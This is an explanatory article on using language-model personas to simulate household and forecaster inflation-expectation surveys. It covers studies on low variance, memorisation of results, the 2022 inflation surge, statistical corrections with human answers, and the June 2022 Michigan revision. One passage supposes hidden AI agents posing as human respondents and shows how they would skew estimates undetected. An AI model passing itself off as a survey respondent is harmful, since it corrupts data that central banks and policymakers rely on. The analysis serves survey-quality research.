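Dalloul and Pfeifer examined whether simulated households disagree as much as real ones. According to Towards Data Science's *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (2026), they tested two sizes of Llama-3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o against the SCE, the Michigan survey and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. For 2020, a Llama-3 model came within a point of the SCE's median of about 3%. Real respondents' answers ranged from about −25% to 27%, while 95% of the simulated answers fell within a two-point range. If the simulated answers followed a bell curve, the New York Fed's measure of disagreement would be about 0.7 points, which would look like near-unanimity.

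Between 44% and 70% of respondents in the human surveys gave an answer more than three points from the most common one, but almost nobody in the synthetic samples did. The 44% comes from the SCE and the 70% presumably from Michigan, since professional forecasters rarely differ by that much. Giving the personas detailed, census-based backgrounds did not help, and neither did telling the model not to look up statistics.

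Rillo, of Yale University, reaches a similar conclusion by splitting the variation in SCE answers into lasting differences between people and changes over time that everybody shares. The real answers vary mostly between people, as if one household expected 2% inflation in January and 3% in February while another expected 8% and then 9%. The synthetic answers vary mostly over time, as if one household expected 3.0% and then 4.0% while another expected 3.1% and then 4.1%. Rillo also finds that the links between demographic traits and expectations are about ten times weaker in the synthetic answers. The synthetic averages follow the SCE well, but in the way a single well-informed person's forecast would.

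Whether the low variance of simulated answers matters depends on how they are used. Wu and colleagues count it as an advantage, because it lets 200 personas replace thousands of people. Goldfayn Frank objects that disagreement affects how people form expectations and how interest rates work through the economy, and that its size changes with inflation. On that view, which is surely right for a central bank, a survey body shouldn't accept a simulation until it has compared the full range of answers, and how uncertain each respondent is, with human data.

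Researchers can increase the spread of a model's answers by raising its "temperature", which makes it choose less likely answers more often. Anesti and colleagues tried seven settings on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. The best match to British households' views of current inflation came at 1.5, the highest setting they tried (above it, the model often returned gibberish). In February 2023, people's answers averaged 8.6% with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, and the model's averaged 9.4% with a standard deviation of 5.0. But the correlation between each person's answer and the matching persona's was −0.01. The model also produced a group of households who thought prices were falling, although the prompt included a 17% rise in food prices. The extra spread came from randomness in the model's choice of answers, not from differences between households. For most of their later analysis,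 Anesti and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which matched the averages less well but gave more coherent answers.

At that setting, some group patterns did appear. The model's poorer households and council tenants reported higher inflation than its richer households and homeowners, roughly in line with official estimates of the inflation each group faces. But the model got the age pattern wrong. In the human survey, people aged 55 to 64 put current inflation about five points higher than people aged 16 to 24 with otherwise similar traits, while the model's older respondents put it 0.4 points lower. The official estimate is 0.6 points lower, so the model was closer to the official estimate than to the survey respondents. In a survey of beliefs this is an error, because older people's mistaken view of prices is part of what the Bank wants to know.

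### Against the assumption that nothing changes

Predicting that a household will repeat its last answer is a simple baseline, but it is surprisingly hard to beat. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, October 2026) compares 13 models against this baseline on 32 prediction tasks drawn from six American household surveys, including the SCE and Michigan's. For each household, the prompt listed demographic traits, earlier answers and recent figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates. A model set up this way can't replace a survey, because it needs each household's previous answers.

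For numerical questions, each model's score is its total error divided by the total error of the no-change assumption, so a score below 1 is an improvement. The best language model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 0.88, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.92. Most of the freely downloadable models scored about 1.0, roughly the same as assuming no change. XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning program that learned each task separately from past answers, beat them all with 0.81.

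Three of the tasks concern the wider economy. The Michigan task is to predict the inflation a household expects over the next year and over the next five to ten years. The other two use the SCE and cover the probabilities people assign to different outcomes and how they revise their forecasts after an inflation surprise. Fable 5.1 placed second on average across the three, tied with XGBoost, and the no-change assumption placed about tenth of 15. So a strong current model can partly predict how a household's expectations will change when given that household's history.

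The models do less well with people who don't change their minds. On questions that ask for probabilities, no model did better than assuming that answers stay the same. In the tasks that don't involve a policy or a shock, 27% of the households' probability answers were identical to their previous ones, but the models kept adjusting them. In months when little happens, a simulated panel would therefore tend to show changes in expectations that real households didn't have.

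The models also overestimated how much households would spend from a rise in income. One SCE question asks how much of a permanent 10% rise in income the household would spend or donate. The median household said 5%, while the three leading models predicted 30% to 40%. A central bank that used such answers to estimate a tax cut's effect on spending would overestimate it by a factor of six or more.

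On questions with a few fixed options, the models made the opposite error and chose the most common answer far too often. In one task, about half of the unemployed people were still unemployed a month later, but the leading models predicted this for 94% to 100% of them and missed everyone who gave up looking for work. If these rates held every month, people would stay unemployed for an average of two more months at 50% and about 17 at 94%. Asking the models for the probability of each outcome, as Verasight did with its synthetic voters, would avoid much of this error.

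Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small free model, Qwen3.5-4B, on about 100,000 past answers and averaged 16 predictions for each household. Its error on ordinary numerical questions fell to 0.87, slightly better than Fable 5.1's. They report that the gains carried over to tasks about policy changes, which they had kept out of the training. The error on those tasks fell from 1.31 to 1.13, which is still worse than assuming that a stimulus payment or a job loss has no effect. The model learned about households in normal times from past answers, but it remained poor at predicting the unusual events for which a policymaker would most want a simulation.

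### Models that have seen the outcome

All ten waves of the experiment that Wu and colleagues repeated took place before GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024. The model's training text probably included the inflation that followed each wave, as well as news stories about what households had told the New York Fed that month. Economists use the term look-ahead for a simulated forecast's use of information from after its supposed date.

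Memory of later inflation makes the simulated households look wiser than real ones. Memory of the survey results is worse, because it spoils the test itself. Suppose that a model with no such memory would answer p for some month, that the survey published s, and that the model's answer moves a share k of the way from p to s. Its error in the test is

(1 − k) × (p − s).

If the published result p is 3%, the model's estimate without recall s is 4.8%, and the weight k on the memorized result is 0.8, the error is about 0.4 points, compared with 1.8 without recall. Next month's survey has no published result to memorize, so k is 0 and the error is the full 1.8 points. A simulation could therefore match thirty years of past surveys and still fail on the first new one it is used for.

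The easiest way to keep a model from using its knowledge of later events is to instruct it not to. Wu and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that it was answering on a given date, that it must not rely on later events, and that it should answer as a typical person would, without using official statistics. To test this, they asked the personas about six famous events, using dates shortly before and after each one. None of the personas reported knowing about the September 11 attacks when the date was before them, and all did when it was a month later. The researchers consider the results strong evidence that the instruction works.

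Passing this test is easier than forecasting inflation without hindsight, though, because a yes-or-no question about a famous event tells the model which fact to withhold. Someone who knows who won an election can easily pretend not to, but would struggle to reconstruct the odds they would have given the week before. Forecasting inflation is much more like reconstructing those odds. Some personas also failed the test. Of those placed in August 2008, 5% said they knew of Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, which happened in September. Of those placed in January 2020, 5% said they knew that COVID-19 had been declared a pandemic, two months before the declaration and before the disease had that name. Wu and colleagues attribute these answers to news coverage leading up to the events.

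Other studies have found that telling a model to ignore later events doesn't work. Dalloul and Pfeifer told their models that they knew of nothing after June 2018 and got the same narrow cluster of answers as without the instruction. Rillo found that look-ahead persists even under strict instructions about dates and is worst in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If that holds generally, newer models will make the problem worse.

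Dalloul and Pfeifer then tried to remove what the model had memorized. They trained the smallest Llama-3.1 further, in two different ways, to stop it reproducing the monthly inflation figures or the published averages of the New York Fed and Michigan surveys. Before this "unlearning", 92% of the simulated answers were exactly the most common value, and none was more than three points away from it. Afterwards, about 43% were more than three points away, close to the SCE's 44%. This suggests that memorization was causing much of the false agreement.

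Retraining restored the spread in expectations but assigned high and low expectations to the wrong people. Dalloul and Pfeifer built 30,000 personas to repeat another information experiment that had been run on real households. One of the two retrained models, like the original Llama, gave the same revisions whatever information it received. The other responded to news from the Fed in the right direction and by about the right amount, at least in its largest group of personas. But it gave some of the highest inflation expectations to graduates and high earners, the reverse of the human pattern.

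A safer approach is to test a model on months after its training data ends. Anesti and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 Turbo because its data ends in September 2021, before British inflation took off. But they found that stated cut-offs aren't always reliable. When they asked successive GPT models for their view of current inflation in the February 2023 survey, with no price information in the prompt, the average answer was about three percentage points higher for each year later a model was released. Some of the models with higher answers had the same official cut-off. Anesti and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's later adjustments, based on user feedback, exposed the models to news of the surge. They also tried six freely downloadable models with suitable dates, but all of them behaved badly in some way.

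This leaves researchers to choose between older models with clear training cutoffs and stronger models that may have memorized the answers. Ideally, researchers would have a series of strong models, each trained only on data from before a fixed date. Anesti and colleagues call for work on such models.

*HouseholdBench* offers some reassurance about memorisation. Huang and colleagues set aside answers that the survey bodies released after 16 February 2026, which is after the cut-off of most of the models they tested, and found no large, systematic change in the numerical scores. They suggest that models are unlikely to have memorised individual households' answers. That is plausible, but a model could easily have memorised the published average, which newspapers report every month.

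The cleanest test is to question people and the model at the same time, because the answers can't already be in the model's training data. Nakazono (2026) registered such a trial, *Real-Time Inflation Expectations*, in July 2026. It gives households and generative AI the same questionnaire and the same information, and compares how they revise their forecasts. The fieldwork was due to run from 10 to 31 August. One month can't show how a model performs during a shock, but a central bank could add a simulated panel to its own survey at almost no cost and have a proper record within a couple of years.

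### The inflation surge of 2022

Central banks need surveys most when the economy behaves in ways it has not for decades. British inflation peaked in October 2022, after a rise unlike any in the years that supplied most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data. Anesti and colleagues prompted the model to answer as the respondents to the Bank's surveys of November 2022 and February 2023. One version of the prompt gave only a person's traits. The other added recent inflation in four parts of the household budget, which for February was 17% for food, 9.8% for restaurants and cafes, 88% for energy and 5% for everything else. Official inflation that month was 9.2%. The table shows average answers at a temperature of 1.5.

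| February 2023 | People | Model, traits only | Model, traits and price news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation over the past year | 8.6% | 2.7% | 9.4% |
| Expected a year ahead | 5.1% | 3.5% | 6.1% |
| Expected two years ahead | 3.8% | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| Expected five years ahead | 3.9% | 3.3% | 5.4% |

With no news in the prompt, the model's estimate was off by six points during the worst inflation in decades. This is unsurprising because its training data ended before the surge, but any model has the same problem when something new happens. When the prompt included the price figures, the model estimated current inflation well, and its error in forecasting inflation a year ahead fell from 1.6 points to 1.1.

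At the five-year horizon, giving the model the news made its answers worse, widening the gap with households' expectations from 0.6 points to 1.5. Real households thought the surge would mostly pass, and their five-year expectation stayed within the range the survey had recorded before. The model's inflation figure stayed high and barely changed from the second year to the fifth. A central bank that had relied on the model in February 2023 would have seen a five-year figure of 5.4%, concluded that the public had lost faith in its target, and perhaps raised interest rates more than it needed to.

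The simulated Americans of Wu and colleagues did much better at the same point in late 2022, when 68% of them explained their forecasts by saying that inflation would return to normal, and it did. The annual rate that the experiment quoted to respondents fell from 8.5% in the third quarter of 2022 to 3.0% a year later. GPT-4.1's training data covers that decline, while GPT-3.5's ends before inflation rose. The models and the countries differ, and GPT-4.1 is far more capable, so look-ahead isn't the only possible explanation. But it would produce this difference, and further back-testing of GPT-4.1 on 2022 can't rule it out.

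Anesti and colleagues also changed one price at a time to test how the model reacted. Food and restaurants make up 17% of the basket of goods behind the official index, so an extra point of inflation there should add 0.17 points overall. The model's answer rose by 0.68, four times as much. Households overreact to food prices too, since they see them every week. In the Bank's surveys up to 2021, an extra point of food and restaurant inflation was associated with a rise of about 0.31 points in what people thought inflation was. The model's response was roughly twice as large, although the human estimate comes mostly from calmer years.

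Other reactions had no human counterpart. The model's answers changed little with inflation in "everything else", nearly four-fifths of the basket, while that inflation was between 0% and 2%, but rose in proportion to it above 2%. The answers stopped rising steadily at extreme rates of food inflation. If every price went up by one more point, inflation would by definition be one point higher, but the model's separate reactions add up to 1.6 points.

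Changing prices one at a time misses how they interact. Anesti and colleagues therefore used Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each price with the average difference it makes across every combination of the others. Energy's contribution rose from 1.7 points to 2.8, which means high energy prices had a larger effect when food prices were also high. Food and restaurants accounted for 6.2 points of the model's average at a temperature of 0, although multiplying their inflation rates by their weights gives only about 2.4. Anesti and colleagues conclude that the model has no consistent picture of inflation. The headline figure can be close to the truth because several errors offset each other, but they may not do so in the next shock, which may come from rents or import tariffs rather than food.

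GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one would surely do the arithmetic better, but it might not simulate households better. Real people's expectations in 2022 did not come from correct arithmetic either, and developers train each generation of models to be more accurate about the economy but have no reason to make it reproduce the public's mistakes. The choice of news also helped the model. Anesti and colleagues gave it four price figures and no news about the war in Ukraine or the government's help with energy bills. Real households had all of this information, and the researchers could pick the four figures that mattered because they were looking back.

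### Professional forecasters and firms

Professional forecasters ought to be easier to simulate than households. They read the same data releases, publish their reasoning and mostly agree with one another, so a model that repeats one well-informed opinion comes closer to matching their answers. Wu and colleagues cite a simulation of the Survey of Professional Forecasters by Hansen and others in which the synthetic forecasters were often more accurate than the human ones. That is useful for producing forecasts, but central banks survey forecasters mainly to learn what they believe, since their clients act on it, and a simulation that is more accurate than the forecasters has not reproduced their beliefs. A model can also appear more accurate because its training data included the outcomes, so only quarters after its training ended give a fair test.

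There is very little evidence on firms. All six surveys in *HouseholdBench* cover households, as do the simulations by Wu and colleagues, Anesti and colleagues, and Utama and colleagues. No published study appears to have simulated a purchasing managers' index, the Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel or the Census Bureau's business survey and compared the results with firms' actual answers.

The household results suggest what would go wrong if a model answered business surveys. These surveys mostly offer a few fixed options, and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer for every person in five of the nine household tasks with that format. A model that did this with firms could answer "same" for all of them, and the diffusion index would stay at 50 whether sales were about to rise or fall. Asking for probabilities would reduce this problem, but the model would still need information about which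 firms had full order books, and a persona made of industry, size and region doesn't include that.

Synthetic responses are in one way easier to test for firms, because the Decision Maker Panel surveys the same named companies month after month. A model could use each firm's past answers to predict its next ones. The Bank of England could then compare the model's error with the error from assuming no change, and check the prediction a year later against the firm's filed accounts.

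## Combining simulated answers with human ones

A survey body can keep interviewing people, perhaps fewer of them, and use a model's predictions to make its estimates more precise. Survey statisticians have long done something similar with census data. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and others extended the idea to machine-learning predictions and called it prediction-powered inference.

### Correcting the model with people

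Suppose a central bank wants to know the average inflation rate that households expect. It surveys n people and records each answer, Y. It builds a persona from each person's traits and has the model answer as that persona, which gives a prediction, f. It also has the model answer as a much larger set of N personas drawn from census records. The estimate is

(average f over the N personas) + (average Y − f over the n people).

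If the personas average 3%, and the surveyed people answer 2 percentage points higher on average than the model predicted for them, the estimate is 5%.

Let H be the true average for all households and M the average the model would give if it answered for all of them. On average, the first part of the estimate equals M and the second equals H − M, so the sum is H whatever M is. If H is 5% and M is 30%, the correction averages −25 points and the estimate still averages 5%.

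Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, stress that this result requires the personas and the respondents to represent the same population. If the persona file covered all adults but the survey covered only household heads, the model's average would differ between the two groups and would not cancel. The corrected estimate also has the same bias as the plain survey average if the people who reply differ from those who don't.

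The method's precision depends on how well the model predicts individuals. The variance of the estimate is

Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n.

With a million personas the first term almost disappears, and the remaining term depends on the variance of the model's errors, Var(Y − f), instead of the variance of people's answers, Var(Y). The errors can vary more than the answers do. If the model's answers are as spread out as people's and have a correlation of ρ with them, Var(Y − f) is 2(1 − ρ) times Var(Y). At a correlation of 0.2 it is 1.6 times as large, so 1,000 interviews combined with the model's answers would be only as precise as 625 interviews alone.

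The remedy is to multiply the model's answers by a weight, λ, in both parts of the estimate. The model's average still cancels. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, derive the best weight, which for a very large N is ρ times the standard deviation of people's answers divided by that of the model's. The variance then falls to (1 − ρ²) × Var(Y) / n, and the survey is as precise as an ordinary one with

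n / (1 − ρ²)

interviews.

### What the correlation buys

The table applies this formula to 1,000 interviews, using the standard deviation of 6 points from the earlier illustrations.

| Correlation between person and persona | Equivalent interviews | Extra interviews | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | ±0.37 points |
| 0.2 | 1,042 | 42 | ±0.36 points |
| 0.4 | 1,190 | 190 | ±0.34 points |
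| 0.7 | 1,961 | 961 | ±0.27 points |

Because the formula squares the correlation, a weak correlation saves very few interviews. Peng and colleagues' digital twins, with an average correlation of about 0.2, belong in the second row. A model that answered 5% for every persona would match the average in the example above exactly, but it would save no interviews because its answers wouldn't reflect differences between households.

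Traits such as age and income explained only 3% of the variation in inflation expectations in the Bank of England's survey, which puts a rough limit on how much simulated answers can add. If a model predicted those patterns perfectly but had no other information about each household, combining its answers with 1,000 interviews would give about the precision of 1,031. Combinations of traits might add a little. If American households are similar, the New York Fed's 1,300 respondents would be equivalent to 1,340, a gain of 40 interviews that would cost $600 at $15 each.

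The number of personas matters too. In an example from Hou and Wang, where simulated and human answers have a correlation of 0.6, combining 100 people with 900 personas gives an estimate about as precise as 148 interviews would. Unlimited personas would raise that to 156. Repeated answers from the same persona don't count as additional personas, because the estimate needs answers from more kinds of people.

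Central banks mostly publish medians, which need one more step. The bank corrects the share of households expecting 3% or less, then the share expecting 4% or less, and so on, and finds the value at which the corrected share reaches one half. The same method gives quartiles, and therefore measures of disagreement based on them. For these statistics, the correlation that matters is between whether each person's answer is at or below the threshold and the model's prediction of whether it is.

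### Gains in real surveys

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on three American survey questions, about diet, the Supreme Court, and whether people live better than their parents did at the same age. The tests used 100 human answers per question and four fairly small models. Without correction, the four ways of generating answers missed the true average by 35% to 86% of its value, averaged over the questions. With a correction and a tuned weight, the error fell to 3% to 5%.

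The combined estimate is unbiased mainly because of the human answers, since a plain average of 100 sound human answers is also unbiased. The model adds precision, but the gain was at most 14%, on the diet question. On the living standards question, the closest of the three to an expectation survey, the gain was between 1% and 6%. Giving the model full weight made the estimates less precise than using human answers alone.

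Researchers can also train the model on human answers, but they need different answers to correct it, because a model tested on its own training answers will look more accurate than it is. With 1,000 human answers, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 200 for training and 800 for correction.

Correcting the average doesn't correct the individual answers. When the team shifted the diet answers to match the corrected average, the error shrank for six of seven groups but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. If a survey body published the corrected average and then released the synthetic answers for other research, those answers would still be uncorrected.

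Wei and Zhu tested 83 questions from two large American surveys, using more than three million census records as personas. Conventional machine-learning programs trained on earlier waves added the equivalent of 12% more interviews on health questions and 7.5% on opinion questions. The best language models added less than 3% on either. Language models are more useful for new questions, which have no earlier waves to learn from. On people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini predicted about as well as a conventional program trained on 1,000 human answers, but less well than one trained on 5,000.

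Digital twins did no better when the goal was to measure the effect of an experiment. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested whether twins could make up for a study that was 10% short of its planned sample. Making up that shortfall requires a correlation of about 0.32 between the answers of twins and people who saw the same version of the experiment. Across 12 experiments, the median correlation was 0.03 and the highest was 0.26. In one experiment, the twins' effect was close to the human one (0.94 standard deviations against 0.76), yet the correlation was 0.003. A company could truthfully call this a successful replication, even though the twins would not have reduced the number of interviews needed.

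### What a simulated respondent is worth

The correction multiplies the value of a survey by a fixed factor. Another way to combine the two sources is to count the model as a certain number of extra people. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, find that number using old questions with known human answers. They look for the most simulated answers a researcher can use before the confidence interval becomes so narrow that it misses the human result too often. In their example, 40% of people say yes and the model's answers average 60%. An interval based on a handful of simulated answers is wide enough to include 40%, but one based on 18 or more excludes it.

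Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, use a simpler measure. A model is worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of r people picked at random. Take a yes-or-no question that splits 60 to 40. One random person has a variance of 0.24 on each option, and a model that typically misses by 10 points has a squared error of 0.01, so it is worth 24 people. Its prediction c then joins a survey of n people, whose result is x, as

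(n × x + r × c) / (n + r),

and the combined estimate is worth n + r respondents.

Across 961 questions from seven survey programmes, the 16 models tested were worth between 6 and 23 human respondents, with Claude Fable 5.2 the best. On 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, after the models were trained, the range was higher, at 7 to 49, partly because most of these polls came from the United States and western Europe, where models do better. Fable was worth 345 respondents on one well-known American survey, against 13 to 79 on the other six programmes, probably because it had seen the published results.

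Adding a model worth 23 people more than doubles the effective size of a 20-person survey, but it adds only 2.3% to a survey of 1,000. This is close to the gain that Wei and Zhu measured for language models with a different method. Unlike the correction, pooling pulls the estimate towards the model, so a model that is 10 points off would shift the result of a 1,000-person survey by about 0.2 points. The figure of 23 is an average, and performance was very uneven, with a tenth of the questions accounting for half of Fable's squared error.

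Asking more models barely helps. Together, the 16 models were worth 25 respondents, while the best one alone was worth 23. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have been worth 207. Using two equally good models instead of one multiplies the worth by 2 / (1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their errors, so a correlation of 0.8 gives a gain of only 11%. Agreement between models is also poor evidence that they are right, because when the best model missed by more than five points, the second best missed in the same direction 93% of the time.

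Giving Fable real answers to other questions in the same survey helped much more than adding other models' predictions. On a weekly American poll, Fable's predictions alone were worth 31 respondents, and adding the predictions of 12 other models raised that to 33. Putting the real results of three other questions into Fable's prompt raised it to 38, and including half the survey's results raised it to about 50.

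### Matching the check to the use

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) proposes choosing checks according to the intended use, because a simulation can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Predictive validity means each simulated answer resembles that of the real person it is based on. Distributional validity means the simulated answers have the right average and spread. Substantive validity means they preserve the relationships a researcher wants to study, such as differences between age groups or countries. The paper does not combine these into one score, because a high mark on one would hide failure on another.

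In a test of the framework on a European Union survey about AI, four models simulated the answers of up to 12,583 real respondents. On general attitudes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the smallest individual errors, but its answers had only 54% of the human standard deviation. GPT-4.1 mini made larger individual errors, but the spread of its answers was 85% of the human spread and its average was almost exactly right. On questions about specific workplace uses of AI, all four models' averages were too low, by 0.26 to 0.69 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

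By this logic, the correction estimator mainly needs predictive validity, because its gain in precision comes from the correlation between simulated answers and individuals' answers, while a synthetic measure of disagreement needs distributional validity. The four models' correlations with people were between 0.29 and 0.40, which would make 1,000 interviews about as precise as 1,090 to 1,190 without the correction. But a survey body couldn't easily achieve that gain, because the profiles included information such as trust in institutions and life satisfaction, which no census file records for millions of people.

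A check also needs a pass mark. Hou and Wang suggest fixing a tolerance in advance and accepting the simulation only if the whole confidence interval for the difference between the simulated and human averages lies inside it. With a standard deviation of 6 points and the usual 90% interval, showing that the two averages are within 0.2 points of each other takes at least 2,400 interviews, even if the true difference is zero. That many interviews would already give the survey body a good human estimate.

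**Testing questionnaires** doesn't require such a match, because no simulated answer reaches the published figure. In *Successfully Navigating the Disruption AI will Bring to Survey Research*, Rothschild, Buskirk and colleagues (2025) rate this use as low risk because an expert can review every suggestion, though they worry that novices will trust a model that overrates a question's readability. Hou and Wang would use simulated replies to spot ambiguous wording and then interview people about it. They also cite a study by Tjuatja and others in which nine models didn't reliably reproduce how people's answers change with the wording. So a model might identify a confusing question, but it probably couldn't have predicted how much a new page layout would change the share of Michigan respondents choosing "same".

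**Filling in missing answers** lets a survey body ask each person fewer questions. Suppose the New York Fed put a question to 650 of its 1,300 respondents and predicted the others' answers from what they had said before. If the predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with people's answers, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 860 interviews. Bang and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of human answers, asking fewer people every question gave better results than asking more people half the questions and simulating the rest. When a survey must divide a limited number of human answers among its questions, *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) recommends collecting more for the questions the model predicts badly.

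**Estimates for small groups** improve the most. Bang and colleagues had models predict poll results for 20 groups of Americans, defined by traits such as age, party and ideology. With no other information, Fable's estimates were as accurate as interviewing 27 members of a group. When its prompt included the real result for the whole population, they were as accurate as interviewing 163. Most of the improvement comes from canceling errors that the model makes for both the group and the whole population. If a poll finds that 40% of everyone expects higher prices, and the model predicts 34% for everyone and 44% for renters, the estimate for renters is 40 + (44 − 34) = 50%. When 25 real interviews per group were added, the best estimate was as accurate as interviewing 186 people, compared with 46 for a standard small-area method with no language model.

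These were mostly political questions from one pollster around an election. The method also relies on the model estimating the gaps between groups correctly. Anesti and colleagues' model got the gap between older and younger Britons wrong, and starting from the correct national average would not have fixed that error.

### When the human sample contains AI answers

The correction treats the survey's answers as the truth about people, but some of those answers may come from hidden AI respondents, which the method cannot detect.

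In the earlier example, people average 5% and the model 3%, with a standard deviation of 6 points for both and a correlation of 0.2. Suppose that one respondent in ten is an AI agent running the same model, with its own persona, and that the agents' answers match the model's predictions exactly. The measured gap between people and model then shrinks from 2 points to 1.8, and the corrected estimate is 4.8%, the same as the plain survey average. But the measured correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.28, and the apparent gain in precision doubles from 4% to 8%. The model would appear to improve while the sample got worse, and the survey body might respond by cutting the number of interviews.

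A rise in the correlation without any change in the model would therefore be worth investigating. This check would still miss some errors. If the one in ten were real people who had all copied "3%" from a chatbot, the average would be off by the same amount, but the correlation would be about 0.19, hardly different from before.

### Old corrections in a new economy

Running a model costs so little that a survey body could run it every week and add to its average answer the gap between people's average and the model's in the last human survey. The error in this estimate is the change in people's average since that survey minus the change in the model's, so the method works only if both averages have changed by the same amount in the same direction.

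Suppose that in a calm year British households put current inflation at 3.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo put it at 2.7%, so the correction is 0.3 points. In February 2023, households said 8.6%. The model still answered 2.7% when its prompt contained no price news, so reusing that correction would have given an estimate of 3.0%, which is far too low. With price news in the prompt, the model answered 9.4%, and the estimate would have been 9.7%, which is too high. The margin of error would not have reflected either error, because it covers only the sampling in the earlier survey. The 0.3-point correction is invented, but Anesti and colleagues reported the February survey and model figures.

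Wang and colleagues, who tested the digital twins, also applied a correction from one group of Americans to another, and note that this works only if the model's errors are the same in both. Hou and Wang suggest stating the largest plausible change in the gap between simulated and human answers, then widening the estimate by that amount on each side. This is open about the uncertainty, but in an inflation surge the range would be several points wide, no more useful than what a central bank could guess without a model.

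In Bang and colleagues' polls, outside information quickly lost its value. Giving Fable real results from other questions in the same survey raised its worth from 30 respondents to 54, but results from the previous week's poll raised it only to 33. The only old answers that helped a lot were earlier results for the same question, typically 12 days old, which were worth 286 respondents by themselves. Fable changed these by less than one percentage point on average. Staying this close to the earlier result would give an excellent forecast in a quiet month, for the same reason that assuming no change is so hard to beat in *HouseholdBench*, but it would miss the effect of a shock in the month it happened.

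Only new human answers can show whether the gap has changed. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* gives no minimum number of interviews, because the number needed depends on the response rate, the subgroup and how much answers vary. With a standard deviation of 6 points, 100 fresh interviews have a margin of error of about 1.2 points, small enough to detect a five-point failure like the one in February 2023. Detecting a change of 0.3 points, the size of the rise in American expectations in September 2026, would take about 1,500 interviews, more than the New York Fed conducts in a month.

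## What central banks and statistical agencies can still decide on

A 0.3-point rise in a survey measure of expected inflation has already helped to move American interest rates. In May 2022 the typical respondent to the Michigan survey expected inflation of 3.0% a year over the next five to ten years, and the early reading for June was 3.3%. Days later the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate by 0.75 points, its largest increase since 1994. By the end of the month Michigan had completed more interviews, and the final June figure was 3.1%.

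AI played no part in this episode, or in the breakdown of Britain's main jobs survey the following year. Both had older causes, such as small samples and people not responding. But they show what happens when unreliable survey data reaches policymakers.

### June 2022

Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had led investors to expect a rate increase of 0.5 percentage points. He gave two reasons for going further, according to the *Transcript of Chair Powell's Press Conference June 15, 2022* (2022). Consumer prices had risen 8.6% over the year to May, more than forecasters expected, and some measures of inflation expectations had gone up. He called the Michigan figure "quite eye catching" and warned that "it might be revised". He also mentioned an index that had begun to rise after a long flat stretch. Fed economists build it from 21 measures of inflation expectations, according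 to Brookings' *What are inflation expectations*.

It is hard to say how much the survey mattered. After the price figures came out, investors saw a considerable chance of a 0.75-point rise, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2022), so the committee might well have chosen it without the Michigan survey. The other evidence on expectations was mixed. Medium-term market-based measures had fallen since the previous meeting, and longer-term ones had not moved. The Fed's index had risen, but it isn't fully separate evidence, because its 21 inputs include household surveys.

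Many officials worried that long-run expectations were starting to drift away from the 2% goal, and that bringing inflation down would do more economic harm if they did. Only one preferred a 0.5-point rate increase. If missing a real drift does much more harm than responding to a false one, it is reasonable to act on a doubtful reading.

The trading news site investingLive (2022) called the revision an embarrassment. That seems harsh, and not only because Powell had said it might happen. If the early reading made up the same share of the month's interviews as it does now, about 420 in 1,000, the later respondents' typical answer must have been about 3.0%, the same as in May:

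0.42 × 3.3 + 0.58 × 3.0 ≈ 3.1.

(Medians don't average exactly like this, but the result should be close.) The early respondents may have been an unusual sample, but only the later ones had news of the rate rise. Pickert (2022), in *Consumer expectations ease from highest in 14 years*, quotes Joanne Hsu, the survey's director, who attributed the late change to a growing share of people expecting extremely low inflation. About half of those people told interviewers they feared a recession or unemployment. That is roughly what one would expect from people who had just heard that the Fed was raising rates quickly, so part of the revision may have been a real change of mind.

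The immediate harm was probably small. Investors scaled back their bets on another 0.75-point rise in July, but the Fed made one anyway because inflation was still far too high. At worst, the early reading affected only how fast the Fed raised rates.

According to *Consumer Sentiment* (2022), which quotes Michigan's final report, long-run expectations were back within their usual range of 2.9% to 3.1%, but uncertainty about them was the highest since 1991. The median did not show this uncertainty. Michigan measures it by the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of people's answers, which AI answers near the target would shrink.

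Waiting two weeks for more interviews can remedy sampling error of this kind, but not the error from AI answers. If a tenth of respondents used a chatbot, they would make up about a tenth of both the early sample and the final one, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the problem. A contaminated survey would also be most likely to lose the people who brought the June figure down, since models rarely give forecasts like theirs and a strict quality check might throw out the humans who do.

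### The Labour Force Survey

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs Britain's Labour Force Survey, in which it asks households who is working, looking for work or doing neither. The official unemployment rate comes from this survey, and the Bank of England uses the rate to judge how much pressure there is on wages. In October 2023 the ONS suspended the survey's estimates over quality concerns (ONS, 2023).

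The survey's problems had built up over several years. When the pandemic began, interviewers stopped visiting homes and the survey moved to the telephone. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of experimental Labour Market Statistics* found that this affected both the response rate and the bias caused by people who didn't reply. At its low point, the survey reached only about 14,000 households in Great Britain.

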